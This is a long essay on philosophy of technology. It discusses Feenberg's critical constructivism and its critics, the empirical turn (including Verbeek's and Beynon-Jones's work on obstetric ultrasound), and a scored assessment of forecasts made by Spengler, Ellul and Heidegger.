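The French telephone company launched its Teletel network nationally in 1982 to give households access to databases. It designed a small terminal, the Minitel, to look like a telephone accessory because it feared that people would reject anything resembling office equipment. It gave the terminals away, and about three million were in use by 1988. According to Feenberg, some users expected to hold conversations on the terminal because it resembled a telephone. The engineers had planned the network for distributing information, but many people used it mainly for anonymous chat, in search of amusement, company and sex, and so turned it into a medium for meeting people.

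Feenberg's other leading case is the campaign by AIDS patients to change medical research. In the 1980s researchers sharply separated testing a drug from caring for the sick. Trials admitted only as many patients as the statistics required, gave some of them a placebo and could exclude people who had already taken experimental drugs. The trial that led to the approval of AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987 shows why both researchers and patients had a case. Of its 282 patients, 19 on the placebo and one on AZT died. The comparison made the short-term benefit clear, but it depended on leaving nearly half the patients without the drug.

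Many AIDS patients could act together because the gay rights movement had already built networks among them. In October 1988 more than a thousand people protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. Soon afterwards officials began to let some patients who could not join a trial take experimental drugs, and activists gained seats on committees that planned federal research. Feenberg argues that a trial is one way to care for people whom medicine cannot yet cure. The patients could therefore appeal to medicine's own duty of care when they challenged its technical rules.

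In 1994 some of the activists, by then in the Treatment Action Group, asked regulators to require a larger trial before approving a new drug, saquinavir, because quick approvals had left patients unsure what worked. Other activists were furious. The dispute supports Feenberg's view that lay people can master technical questions, but it also shows that patients' interests did not point to a single best design.

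### Strict determinism and its weaker relatives

In all these cases, outside pressure changed a technology or its rules, and the system kept working. That is enough to refute strict determinism, which holds that technology can develop along only one path. Determinists can still ask why capitalist and communist factories looked so alike if technology can take many forms. Feenberg answers that the Soviet Union adopted Western machines and management methods, and with them the division between managers who plan and workers who obey. On this account, the factories were alike because of copying, not technical necessity. His answer removes one argument for determinism, but it doesn't include an example of a large industrial economy that took another route.

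The cases are weaker evidence that the public can steer technology, because the redesigns mostly came after people had seen the harm. Feenberg accepts that public demands arise "almost always a posteriori". In Flint, Michigan, which changed its water source in 2014, residents noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, and a scientist helping them found lead in it. Officials did not admit the problem until the autumn of 2015. Flint is a good example of Feenberg's point that ordinary complaints and scientific tests can support each other, but some of the town's children had swallowed lead before anyone corrected the mistake. Correcting mistakes after the event works badly for harms that appear late or can't be undone, which is why Jonas wanted forecasts of disaster to guide decisions in advance.

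The reforms also changed only parts of each system. Congress required safer boilers but left the owners to run the steamboat business. AIDS activists changed who could get experimental drugs, but companies still decided which drugs to develop and what to charge. A defender of Ellul can accept all of this, because Ellul allowed for particular successes and denied only that people control the larger tendency. Feenberg also chose cases in which the public won, and to judge how often it can win, he would need to count the campaigns that failed.

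### Thomson on the purpose of democratic control

Feenberg hopes that the separate struggles of AIDS patients, environmentalists and computer users will converge into an alliance strong enough to democratise design permanently. Thomson doubts this because, he argues, egalitarian groups dislike coercion and tend to insist on unanimity, so their large alliances often split.

Thomson's more philosophical objection is that Feenberg is closer to Heidegger than he admits. Feenberg accuses Heidegger of essentialism, the view that all modern technology shares one fixed nature, yet he ends by recommending "a historical concept of essence". Thomson thinks Heidegger meant roughly this by the word, since Heidegger's "essence" of technology is how things appear to people in one period of history. Thomson also asks what democratic control is for. If people want control for its own sake, Heidegger would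 say they still see the world as something to manage. But if they want a future in which efficiency is no longer the dominant aim, they want much of what Heidegger wanted.

In *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology*, Feenberg concedes several of Thomson's points but rejects his separation of "ontological" questions, about how anything appears to people at all, from "ontic" questions about particular things such as dams and telephones. Thomson admits that Heidegger judged particular technologies badly, but thinks the ontological theory survives. Feenberg replies that the bad judgements follow from the theory. He had already argued in *Democratic Rationalization* that Heidegger's thinking was too abstract to distinguish between farming methods and the Holocaust.

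Feenberg and Thomson later came closer together. According to a review of Thomson's *Heidegger on Ontotheology*, Thomson argues that the change Heidegger wanted also requires changes in the ontic world, and is not a retreat into quiet contemplation. The AIDS campaign suggests how this could work. Heidegger had cited talk of a clinic's "supply" of patients as a sign that people were becoming resources. Patients who insisted that a trial should also care for them were objecting to being treated as resources, and they did so by changing the rules of admission. Feenberg can therefore claim that redesign sometimes affects how people appear to one another. Thomson can reply that the campaign mattered for this reason, and not just because the patients gained power.

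### Whose demands count as democratic

Unlike Thomson, who questions the aim of democratic control, the political philosopher Gerald Doppelt argues that it might produce worse technology. In *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, he imagines workers who win a slightly safer or more pleasant machine, while other people, whom nobody consulted, lose their jobs as a result. Some users have gained power over a design, but it is hard to call the outcome democratic. Doppelt concludes that Feenberg needs a standard for deciding whose interests should prevail.

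Doppelt's own standard for democratic change is equality. When disabled people campaigned for ramps, they won the same access to streets and public buildings that other citizens had. By this standard, the ramps would have made society more democratic even if officials had built them unprompted. The Minitel seems to him a different case, because the company found its customers' new use profitable and built it into the product. Doppelt adds that managers claim authority over machines both as technical experts and as the owners' representatives. Showing that a design was not technically necessary does not by itself answer the claim that the owner is entitled to choose it.

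Feenberg's reply, published with the essay, is persuasive about property. He says that when public health is at stake, firms rarely rely on ownership alone and usually add that regulation would be inefficient, as the steamboat owners did when they complained about the cost of safer boilers. Refuting the claim about efficiency therefore weakens their whole argument. He also defends the Minitel case, arguing that a network that lets people talk to each other serves freedom of speech and assembly as well as consumer taste. But its users gained no say in how the company ran the network or what it charged, so Doppelt's description fits better.

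Feenberg is less convincing on the standard itself. He appeals to a "humanistic tradition" that values the full development of human abilities, and uses it to reject racist movements however popular they are. This settles the easy cases but not Doppelt's example, in which the safer machine protects some people's abilities and the lost jobs waste other people's.

In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg concedes that democratic publics have made bad decisions, and he cites the movement against vaccination as a warning. He says that public challenges to experts must "uncover actual problems capable of solution". This condition is sensible, but people may not know whether a problem is real until somebody has tested it. A volume on Feenberg edited by Cressman includes a chapter on hydroxychloroquine whose title calls the case a "distorted democratization". In 2020 many Americans, including the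 president, promoted this malaria drug as a treatment for COVID-19, and the demand for access to it resembled the one AIDS patients had made. Only a trial with a comparison group could show that the drug gave no benefit. In a large British trial, 27 per cent of hospital patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25 per cent of those who received usual care.

### The market and the friendly machine

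The philosopher Tyler Veak criticises Feenberg from the left. In *Do We Need a Critical Theory of Technology?*, Feenberg says Veak accuses him of concentrating on local struggles over particular technologies and forgetting the world market, which draws everything it touches into consumer capitalism. Feenberg remarks that he had hoped to occupy this position himself.

Feenberg's later exposition gives capitalism a larger part. He uses "operational autonomy" to mean managers' freedom to make decisions without answering to the workers and neighbours those decisions affect. He argues that managers tend to choose designs that preserve this freedom, and that competition pushes them to do so whatever their personal motives. Each new regulation reduces this freedom a little, and enough of them would add up to a fully democratic system.

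That answers Veak in principle, but Feenberg also describes a change in the opposite direction. He writes that the internet once widened public debate, but that a few large corporations have since taken control of it and redesigned it to collect personal data. The boiler rules lasted because inspectors and courts enforced them. Internet users had little comparable protection, so companies could undo the users' gains.

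The sociologist Graeme Kirkpatrick is more sympathetic, but he thinks Feenberg looks for domination in too few places. In *Technical politics*, Kirkpatrick (2020) argues that Feenberg associates domination with designs that plainly put efficiency first, such as the assembly line. Sociable, attractive designs can also exploit people, for example when an app steers its users towards a narrow set of actions and a fixed idea of who they are. A bluntly efficient machine, meanwhile, can serve a good purpose. Kirkpatrick adds that Feenberg leaves some of the criticism unfinished in his hurry to find hopeful political movements.

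Feenberg cites the book in *Critical Constructivism* but does not answer it point by point. His idea of operational autonomy offers a partial reply, because it concerns who controls a design and whose interests they can ignore, however cold or friendly the machine looks. By that standard, the Minitel is a less hopeful example than he made it. Its users enjoyed the chat, but the telephone company still set the terms and charged them for the time they spent on it.

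## The charge of vagueness and the empirical turn

Feenberg's theory draws on particular technologies, such as steamboat boilers and drug trials. Heidegger, Ellul and Marcuse wrote mostly about technology as a whole, and since the late 1970s other philosophers have complained that these three were too vague to learn from the facts. Many who agreed began to study individual technologies in use, a change the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis named the "empirical turn". These philosophers gave different accounts of what was wrong with the earlier work, and critics now say they neglect the larger questions.

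### The same answer for every technology

Don Ihde, who had tested Heidegger's description of a Greek temple by substituting a nuclear power station, wrote that for Heidegger every technology ended up with "exactly the same output or analysis", so the method could not be used to distinguish playing a musical instrument from manipulating genes. Zwier, Blok and Lemmens (2016), in *Phenomenology and the Empirical Turn*, quote the remark to answer it. They note that Ihde admired what Heidegger wrote about giant industrial technologies, and objected to his treating everything else in the same way.

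Someone who believes that enframing is the essence of all modern technology knows the result of an investigation before starting it. On this view, a dam turns a river into a supply of power, a hearing aid turns speech into a signal to amplify, and an online dictionary turns a language into stock to call up. Each description is partly true, but the believer would reach the same verdict whatever these devices did for people.

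Heidegger allowed no exceptions when he remarked that the Rhine was still a river only as a sight for tour groups. On his account, an unvisited river would have counted as water power and a popular one as a tourist resource. Ellul allowed none either, since he classed successful reforms as further techniques. Heidegger took this disregard for differences to an extreme in his Bremen lectures, where he equated mechanised farming with the death camps.

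The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be false. A philosopher may reasonably reply that enframing is a concept, not a scientific theory. But Heidegger also claimed that people were losing every other way of seeing a river and that no group of statesmen could slow technical progress, and these claims do rule things out.

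Achterhuis applies Popper's test to Borgmann, writing that he cannot think of one finding that might falsify the device paradigm. He is right about Borgmann's broadest claim, which concerns happiness, because Borgmann explains away people who say they are content. But the study of drivers who used satellite navigation could have refuted his narrower claim about lost skills.

Achterhuis thinks that the classical critics habitually treated utopian texts as reports on the present. Lewis Mumford, for instance, claimed that Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* had become a description of actual society. Achterhuis finds that Mumford's evidence comes almost entirely from other texts, including a later essay by Huxley, forecasts by the RAND Corporation and a nineteenth-century utopian novel. Mumford cited no research on how Americans lived with their new machines.

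Achterhuis makes a similar complaint about the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described modern society in terms of the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. In reply, Achterhuis cites a Dutch party programme which reported that a third of the residents of big cities did not live at their registered address. This evidence is thin, since people missing from one register may appear in many others, but it is at least the kind of fact that could show Foucault to be wrong.

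### Three explanations of what went wrong

In *Beyond the Empirical Turn*, Cera (2020) traces the movement's name to a 1997 book on six American philosophers, edited by Achterhuis and published in English in 2001. The movement had at least three branches. Bosschaert and Blok show that all of them called the classical critics abstract and pessimistic but explained these faults differently.

Ihde's school, postphenomenology, combines phenomenology (the study of how things appear in experience) with pragmatism (an American tradition that starts from what people do). Its members blame abstraction itself, so they start with one technology in use and build theories from there. Ihde's favourite examples include sardine cans that gold prospectors left behind in New Guinea, which local people wore as ornaments on their heads. He concluded that an object has no fixed identity apart from its uses, and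 called this "multistability".

Feenberg objects to the classical critics' claims that technology has one fixed essence and that nobody can change its course. He does not object to abstraction, and his own theory of modern society is abstract. He therefore moves between a political theory and cases such as the Minitel.

The analytic philosophers Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers criticise the habit of judging technology morally from outside, without studying how engineers design and maintain things. Their branch of philosophy studies engineers' practices and concepts and mostly leaves society out. One of its results is that an artefact has both a physical structure and a function. A physicist could describe every part of a stopped clock without mentioning that it is broken, because "broken" makes sense only in relation to what a clock is for.

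Abstraction explains why the classical critics reached the same result so often, but not why they were gloomy. Marx and the post-war modernization theorists also wrote about technology in general, and they were hopeful. Moralism doesn't explain the gloom either, since a moralist can approve of technology. Feenberg's explanation fits better, because anyone who believes that technology is harmful in essence and beyond control has reason to despair. Bosschaert and Blok suggest another cause, the critics' experience of industrialisation and two world wars. They wonder whether today's philosophers would stay cheerful if a technology caused a major crisis.

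### What Verbeek found in ultrasound

*Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) applies the new method to the two scans that Dutch clinics offered pregnant women. The first, at 10 to 12 weeks, dated the pregnancy and helped estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at 20 weeks, looked for defects and came four weeks before the legal limit for abortion.

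Verbeek argues that the ultrasound scanner does more than make the fetus visible. It enlarges a fetus a few centimetres long to the size of a newborn and shows it without its mother's body, as if it were already a separate person. Parents may learn the sex, choose a name and put the picture in the baby album. The scanner also measures the fetus and expresses its condition as risks, so the fetus becomes a patient as well. Doctors come to know more about the fetus than the mother does, and others may start to see her as an environment they should monitor for the baby's safety. Fathers often feel more involved, and employers give them time off for a scan more readily than for a visit to the midwife.

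Verbeek thinks the scan's most important effect is that parents must decide whether the pregnancy continues. Suppose that the first scan and a blood test put each of 1,000 women at a 1 in 200 risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. To be certain, they need amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle. Verbeek estimates that this causes a miscarriage in about 1 in 250 cases. If all 1,000 women have the test, doctors will find about five affected pregnancies and cause about four miscarriages, nearly all of unaffected fetuses. Couples who came mainly to see their baby now have to weigh these risks. They can't avoid choosing by refusing the scan, because refusal is also a decision in a country where most people accept it.

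Enframing partly fits fetal scanning. A clinic that checks a fetus for defects is inspecting it much as a factory inspects its products. But the same picture can make parents love the child more and may lead them to reject an abortion, as anti-abortion campaigners hope. The scan also gives parents a responsibility that earlier parents did not have, so they are not merely material for the clinic to process. A Heideggerian could answer that putting the unborn on a screen is itself enframing, however the parents respond, but this leaves out the difference between responding with love and requesting an abortion, which is what matters most to the parents.

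Heidegger's ideas can still be useful here. *Foetal Space in Real Time* combines them with feminist theory to interpret ultrasound images. Verbeek's findings also come only partly from the new method. He takes the points about the separate person and the absent mother largely from feminist and nursing scholars who had been writing since the 1980s, and the review *A Picture Paints a Thousand Words* lists him as one of several authors who make them. His own contribution is mostly an account of how the machine helps turn parents into decision-makers.

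### What counts as empirical

Bosschaert and Blok mainly object that proponents of the empirical turn never defined "empirical". Postphenomenologists use the word to mean moving from a case to a theory, Feenberg uses it to mean applying the methods of sociologists of technology, and the analytic philosophers also use it to mean studying engineers. These differences can make arguments hard to settle. In 2015 the Dutch philosopher Pieter Lemmens wrote that digital technologies were undermining people's ability to act together. Verbeek replied in *The Struggle for Technology* that this was as abstract and gloomy as the classical critics' work. Lemmens defended his approach, and the two could not agree because they meant different things by "empirical".

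Postphenomenologists also sometimes break their own rule that theories should grow out of cases. Verbeek and a colleague applied their existing theory to the relation between technology and religion and left the study of particular technologies for later.

Bosschaert and Blok distinguish "methodological" case studies from "impressionistic" ones. A social scientist who conducts interviews has to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to analyse the answers, partly to avoid finding only what she expected. Philosophers who describe a technology themselves rarely follow such a method. Their descriptions can suggest good ideas but are poor evidence that those ideas are true.

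Ultrasound illustrates the difference. In *Re-visioning Ultrasound through Women's Accounts of Pre-abortion Care in England*, Beynon-Jones (2015) analysed interviews with 23 women who had a scan as part of abortion care. Several chose not to look at the screen. One of them pictured the image anyway, because she had seen so many television programmes in which happy couples watch their baby move. The women thought such joy came from the pregnancy being wanted, not from the scan itself.

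Beynon-Jones cites other research that supports the same conclusion. Canadian sonographers describe the fetus to expectant mothers as if it had a personality, while Greek sonographers say little and treat the scan mainly as a medical test. In South African and Canadian studies of women seeking abortions, most of those who chose to look at the image found it a positive experience, and it did not change their decision.

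Most of the women Beynon-Jones interviewed were white and highly educated, so the interviews cannot show how common any reaction is. They do show that a scan does not make the fetus a person for everyone. Verbeek could accept this, since his school holds that a technology's effects depend on its use, but his article often describes the effects as if the machine alone determined them. Researchers can correct Verbeek's description by asking the people concerned, which they cannot do with Heidegger's remark about the tour groups.

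Philosophers also have to choose which technologies to study. Ritter (2024), in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, points out that postphenomenologists neither define technology nor explain how they select their cases. Choosing the newest devices may miss those that change people's lives the most, and choosing those with the largest effects requires knowing the effects before studying them. If philosophers ask what society needs, they will hear more from some groups than from others. Without a rule, they may pick cases that suit the theory, as Feenberg did when he relied on campaigns that had succeeded. The classical critics were accused of using technologies as mere illustrations, and a badly chosen case study is open to the same objection.

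### Usefulness as a standard

Zwier, Blok and Lemmens object that Ihde and Verbeek refute a claim Heidegger never made. They argue that enframing concerns how people relate to things before they start to describe them. It is not a class to which every machine belongs, so a violin that doesn't fit the class is no counterexample.

Zwier, Blok and Lemmens then ask how Ihde and Verbeek can call their own descriptions more adequate than Heidegger's. Ihde and Verbeek reject appeals to what technology is in itself or to how every human mind must work, so in practice they appeal to results. Ihde wrote that the sharpest criticism of Heidegger's analysis was that it had no utility, and Verbeek recommends his theory partly because it helps designers. Zwier, Blok and Lemmens see judging thought by its usefulness as an example of enframing, so in their view Ihde and Verbeek still work inside the way of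 seeing they claim to have left behind.

Ihde's phrase was careless, as this objection shows, but he called the analysis useless because it could not distinguish a musical instrument from genetic manipulation. A description that misses such a difference is inaccurate as well as unhelpful. Whether usefulness amounts to enframing also depends on the purpose. A theory that helps a midwife see when parents feel pressed into a decision is useful, yet it doesn't turn them into stock. If everything that helps anyone counts as enframing, the term is again too broad to distinguish one case from another.

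The defence also creates a problem for Heidegger's supporters. If the violin can't be evidence against enframing, the power station on the Rhine can't be evidence for it. They can say the power station only helps readers notice something, but then they need another way to find out whether what readers notice is there.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Smith (2021), in *Necessity, Entailment, Shared Agonism*, agrees that postphenomenologists already ask what makes an experience possible, though about one artefact at a time. Verbeek, for example, describes how a scanner makes a new kind of parenthood possible.

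Cera is harsher and calls the empirical turn "ontophobic", meaning afraid of questions about what things fundamentally are. He thinks it was right to reject Heidegger's mystical talk of technology as an event in the history of being, but that it also reduced philosophers to problem-solvers like Mr Wolfe, the fixer in the film *Pulp Fiction*. A problem disappears once somebody solves it, whereas a question in his sense, such as "What is technology?", can remain worth asking without ever having a solution. If philosophers replace that question with "How does this device work?", engineers will answer better than they can.

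The last point doesn't follow. Verbeek's question about parents concerns a single device, but it isn't an engineering question. Cera is right that a question can be worth asking even if nobody can settle it. But the classical critics also gave answers, often with great confidence, and these included predictions about politics and everyday life.

### Which questions need which level

Lemmens and Van Den Eede (2021), in *Rethinking Technology in the Anthropocene*, give a more practical reason for returning to large questions. The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the present age, in which human activity changes the whole planet. They argue that studies of local use are too narrow now that technology affects the climate and, through artificial intelligence, nearly every part of society. Blok (2022), in *The Ontology of Technology Beyond Anthropocentrism and Determinism*, calls climate change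 the blind spot of contemporary philosophy of technology. He also suggests that single inventions can alter the general conditions in which people live. The steam engine, for example, helped to commit whole countries to burning coal.

Studies of use can also miss where an object comes from. Verbeek's article, for example, does not discuss the metals in a scanner, though he could explain what parents see without them. *Vertical Technologies and Relational Values* (2025) accepts the complaint that the empirical turn neglected mining and other extraction of materials, and notes that a handbook on philosophy after the turn hardly mentions the environment. It adds that the turn was never the whole of philosophy of technology.

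Bosschaert and Blok use Twitter to show what each approach can and can't explain. A postphenomenologist might study how it changes friendship, Feenberg might ask whether it helps democracy, and an analytic philosopher might examine which concepts its engineers used. On Twitter, as in search engines and automated share trading, firms collect data and algorithms act on people without anyone stepping in. Someone has to compare many systems, rather than describe Twitter alone, to see this shared pattern.

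They also criticise Verbeek's answer to the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who held that mass-produced goods have no meaning for people. Verbeek objected that people do become attached to such things. Someone who has kept a chipped factory mug for thirty years is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can love a mass-produced object, but not to the claim that people usually throw such objects away, which depends on what most owners do. Jaspers's critics therefore have to decide which claim he was making before they look for evidence. Ellul's law that every available technique will be used allows no exceptions, so the unused poison gas of the Second World War was enough to refute it.

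Nobody could discover global warming by studying one driver and her car, because it comes from billions of engines and boilers together. Climate scientists still make claims about the whole planet that measurements can contradict. Dafoe's account of competition is also general, and a historian can test it by looking for rival states that held back. A claim about technology can therefore be large in scale without being vague, as long as it rules out some possible facts.

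Ultrasound scanning raises questions at several levels. A hospital needs interviews like those of Beynon-Jones to find out how staff should offer patients the chance to look at the screen. A health ministry needs national figures from before and after the 20-week scan was introduced to find out whether it has led to more abortions for minor defects such as a harelip, as Verbeek suspects based on a newspaper report. It is also fair to ask whether medicine as a whole is teaching people to regard children as products to inspect, a question close to Heidegger's. Anyone who answers yes should first explain how clinics, parents and laws would differ if the answer were no.

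## How the pessimists' predictions turned out

Some object that the ruin the classical critics of technology predicted has not come. The critics' admirers reply by quoting sentences from the 1920s that seem to describe the 1930s. Each side tends to quote the forecasts that suit it, so the record is better judged by criteria that could have been set before the outcomes were known.

### Rules for scoring a forecast

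In a footnote to *The Decline of the West*, Spengler cited an 1896 book by R. Mewes, who connected wars with sunspots, weather and the positions of the planets, and predicted a great war between 1910 and 1920. Adorno, who quotes the footnote in a 1950 essay reprinted in *Prisms*, thought it came close to astrology. The war came, but Europe's great powers had started four or five general wars in the previous two centuries, so anyone who picked a ten-year period at random had about a one-in-five chance of being right.

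Mewes's forecast had a date and a clear test, but it does not support his theory. Scoring a forecast therefore means recording the claim and its date, deciding what would count as success, checking the outcome, and asking whether people with the opposite outlook would have predicted something else. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Spengler understood where the West was heading. If a forecast had a 60 per cent chance of coming true if he did and a 50 per cent chance if he did not, its success would raise the reader's confidence only to about 55 per cent (0.6 ÷ 1.1). If it had only a 20 per cent chance of coming true if he did not understand, its success would raise the reader's confidence to 75 per cent (0.6 ÷ 0.8).

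The choice of which predictions to count matters just as much. In 1936 Spengler wrote to Hans Frank, a Nazi lawyer, that in ten years a German Reich would probably no longer exist. People repeat this remark because it came true and overlook the ones in his letters that did not. A fairer rule is to take the main forecasts from each author's published texts and interviews, whether or not they came true. Deciding which forecasts are the main ones still requires judgment, and a different choice would change the totals.

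### Twelve forecasts

| Forecast | Test | Outcome | Did optimists expect otherwise? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spengler, 1922: party rule is in decline in the West and strongmen will replace it | Do Western voters still change their rulers? | Many democracies fell by 1942; nearly all of Western Europe's came back; his period for strongmen runs to 2200 | Yes | Partly right so far |
| Spengler, 1922: small volunteer armies replace millions of conscripts | Who fought the next great war? | Tens of millions of conscripts | No | Wrong |
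| Spengler, 1931: industry moves to low-wage countries outside the West | Shares of world manufacturing | China: about 3% in 1928, about 28% in 2023 | No | Right |
| Spengler, 1931: this move ruins Western workers | Western living standards | US output per person is more than seven times its 1931 level | Yes | Wrong |
| Spengler, 1931: gifted people desert technical work | Western research and invention | The EU had about two million full-time researchers in 2021 | Yes | Wrong |
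| Spengler, 1931: other peoples discard machines once they have beaten the West | None, because he gave no date | No sign of it | Yes | Cannot score |
| Ellul, 1954: police methods lead to the supervision of every citizen | Do states keep records on nearly everyone? | Some do; courts and parliaments have limited others | Yes | Partly right |
| Ellul, 1962: propaganda standardises opinion | Do people's opinions converge? | Within political camps, but not between them | Yes | Partly right |
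| Ellul, 1964: the golden age that scientists promise for 2000 would need a dictatorship | Did it arrive without one? | It did not arrive | Yes | Cannot score |
| Heidegger, 1955: atomic power will soon secure the world's energy forever | Nuclear power's share | About 9% of the world's electricity in 2024 | No | Wrong |
| Heidegger, 1955: calculation "may someday" be the only accepted thinking | None | Unclear | Yes | Cannot score |
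| Heidegger, 1966: cybernetics takes the place of philosophy | Which of the two survives? | Philosophy, if the words are literal | Yes | Cannot score |

One forecast was right, three were partly right, four were wrong and four cannot be scored. The one that was right is the least impressive, because optimists made it too. Spengler wrote that East Asia, India and South America were building industries that would compete through low wages, but Karl Marx had already predicted in 1853 that railways would bring modern industry to India. They disagreed about the consequences. Spengler called the unemployment of 1931 "no mere crisis, but the beginning of a catastrophe", yet by 1944 American unemployment was down to about 1 per cent. Competition from low-wage countries did hurt some workers badly. Economists including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor estimated that Chinese imports eliminated at least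 two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, but that is far from the end of the Western economy.

Spengler was more completely wrong about talent. He thought able young people were turning from machines to sport, Indian philosophy and the occult, and that employers would soon have only second-rate recruits. Within about twenty years, Western engineers and scientists had built the jet engine, the nuclear reactor, the electronic computer and the transistor. He also reported that small farmers' horse-drawn ploughs were replacing tractors in Argentina, Java and elsewhere. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. He did better on fuel, dismissing the fear that coal would run out because he expected engineers to find other sources of power.

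Farrenkopf (1991) defends the relevance of *Man and Technics* by pointing to the ecological crisis. Spengler wrote that felling forests for newsprint was changing the climate and endangering farming. He was right to worry about the climate when few people did, though the main cause turned out to be the burning of coal, oil and gas. But he described this as already happening in 1931, and it played little part in his forecast of collapse, which he blamed on weariness, mutiny and treason. According to The New York Review of Books, the book added little to warnings social critics had been giving for a generation.

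Ellul's forecast about the police is harder to judge. By 1989 East Germany's secret police held files on millions of people. In 2013 leaked documents showed that an American intelligence agency was collecting the telephone records of millions of citizens suspected of nothing, which is close to what Ellul described. But Congress ended that programme in 2015, and in 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a law that made telephone companies store everyone's records. Ellul did not expect parliaments and courts to succeed in limiting surveillance. He also expected the state to grow, and French public spending has risen from about 35 per cent of economic output in 1960 to about 57 per cent in 2024. He deserves little credit for this, because social democrats who wanted a larger state expected it too.

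In *Propaganda* (1962) Ellul argued that modern propaganda hardens vague opinions into fixed, standard ones. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with consistently liberal or consistently conservative views rose from 10 to 21 per cent between 1994 and 2014. Ellul was right that opinions would harden. But the American parties have moved apart, so if he meant that a whole country would come to think alike, he was wrong about the United States.

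Ellul's case is stronger on forecasts for the year 2000. At the end of the American edition of *The Technological Society*, he discusses predictions by American and Soviet scientists published in the French weekly *L'Express* in 1960. The scientists expected that by 2000 trips to the moon would be routine, all food would be synthetic, disease and famine would be gone, and the world's population would have quadrupled and then stopped growing. By 2000 the population had doubled, hundreds of millions of people were still undernourished, and nobody had been to the moon since 1972.

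As Matlack explains, Ellul objected that the scientists never asked how society would get there, and thought that only a totalitarian dictatorship could impose such changes. He did not refute their forecasts one by one. Nobody can say whether he was right about the dictatorship, because the changes did not happen, but his judgment of the scientists was sounder than their forecasts. He also distrusted darker fantasies. In his later book *The Technological System*, he mentions *Alphaville*, Jean-Luc Godard's 1965 film about a city ruled by a computer, and says that such pictures of future society will never come true.

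Heidegger made his clearest mistake by trusting enthusiasts. In a 1955 speech in his home town, published in English in *Discourse on Thinking*, he said, as the nuclear industry's promoters did, that atomic power would satisfy every demand for energy and that engineers could soon build reactors anywhere on earth. He also quoted the chemist Wendell Stanley, who had just told a meeting of Nobel laureates that chemists would soon be able to change living substance at will. Biologists acquired a cheap and precise tool for editing genes only in 2012, and they still cannot change organisms at will. Heidegger accepted both forecasts and disputed only whether the result would be good, and pessimists who do this repeat the optimists' errors about technology.

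In the *Spiegel* interview, the editors asked Heidegger what would take philosophy's place, and he answered cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Cybernetics had faded as a named discipline by the 1980s, and universities still teach philosophy. Admirers reply that he meant the habit of treating everything as information to be steered, which has certainly spread. But on that reading he never said what philosophy's replacement would look like, so the forecast could hardly be proved wrong.

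### Adorno on Spengler's forecasts

Adorno's essay on Spengler was an early attempt to check a pessimist's forecasts against events. Immanen (2021), in *Days of the Cavemen?*, traces the essay to lectures Adorno gave at Columbia University between 1938 and 1941, and to a first version published in 1941. Adorno despised Spengler's politics and thought his theory of plant-like cultures was nonsense. But he also thought the professors who had refuted Spengler on points of detail in the 1920s had missed something, because the world had since moved in the direction Spengler described.

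The forecasts that impressed Adorno came from the second volume of *The Decline of the West*, under the heading of "Caesarism", Spengler's word for rule by strongmen at the end of a civilisation. Spengler wrote that political parties first serve a programme, then their officials, and finally a leader. He compared the press to an army whose soldiers, the readers, do not know the purpose of the war and will storm through the streets and break windows when the press gives the signal. Adorno remarked that "Spengler predicted Goebbels", thinking of the pogroms that Nazi officials had presented as spontaneous outbursts.

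Adorno's best example concerns the German constitution of 1919. Spengler thought it left power with party machines that answered to nobody, and added: "A few small alterations and it confers unrestricted power upon individuals." In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which took the form of a constitutional amendment and let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Spengler's precise forecast came true within eleven years, and the constitution's supporters would certainly have predicted otherwise. It deserves far more weight than the forecast about factories in Asia, though it was not entirely original. Adorno suggested in 1950 that Spengler had drawn on the sociologist Robert Michels, who had argued before the First World War that organisations always end up controlled by a few leaders.

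But Adorno did not record all of Spengler's misses. He listed among the astonishing forecasts Spengler's claim that professional armies would replace conscripts, so that "hundreds of thousands will once again serve where there are now millions". When Adorno first published the essay, in 1941, Germany and the Soviet Union were fighting each other with millions of conscripts. The United States did not end conscription until 1973, for reasons that had little to do with the wars Spengler predicted for the inheritance of the world.

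Whether Spengler's forecast of democratic decline looks right also depends heavily on when it is judged. The political scientist Samuel Huntington counted 29 democracies in 1922 and 12 in 1942, so Spengler looked right when Adorno was writing. By 1980 Spain, Portugal and Greece had replaced their dictators with elected governments, and he looked wrong. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, which may support the forecast. A table in the first volume of *The Decline of the West* puts the formation of Caesarism between 2000 and 2200. By that schedule Hitler came too early to count as a success, and the forecast has more than 170 years left to run. Only part of it can be judged now, because Spengler also wrote that party rule had been in full decline since the First World War. Admirers who credit him with foreseeing Hitler and also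 say that the real Caesars are still to come are using two different timetables.

Spengler was also vague about who the Caesars would be. An essay excerpted on the history website Bunk points out that he left open whether "billionaires or generals" would rule, although elsewhere he defined Caesarism as the victory of violence over money. Immanen asks whether Adorno's reading can help explain "Trumpism", which he calls the Caesarism of our day. Donald Trump does resemble Spengler's description in his use of the media and his personal hold over a party. But he left office after losing an election, though he tried to overturn the result, and he returned by winning another. A definition of Caesarism broad enough to include both him and Hitler would also include leaders from most other decades.

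Adorno raised another difficulty when he called Spengler and writers like him "diligent promoters" of the course they claimed to foresee. VQR reports that Spengler boasted that the nationalist movement had gained its impetus from his essay "Prussianism and Socialism". If that was even partly true, he helped bring about the fall of German democracy, which makes it weaker evidence of his foresight.

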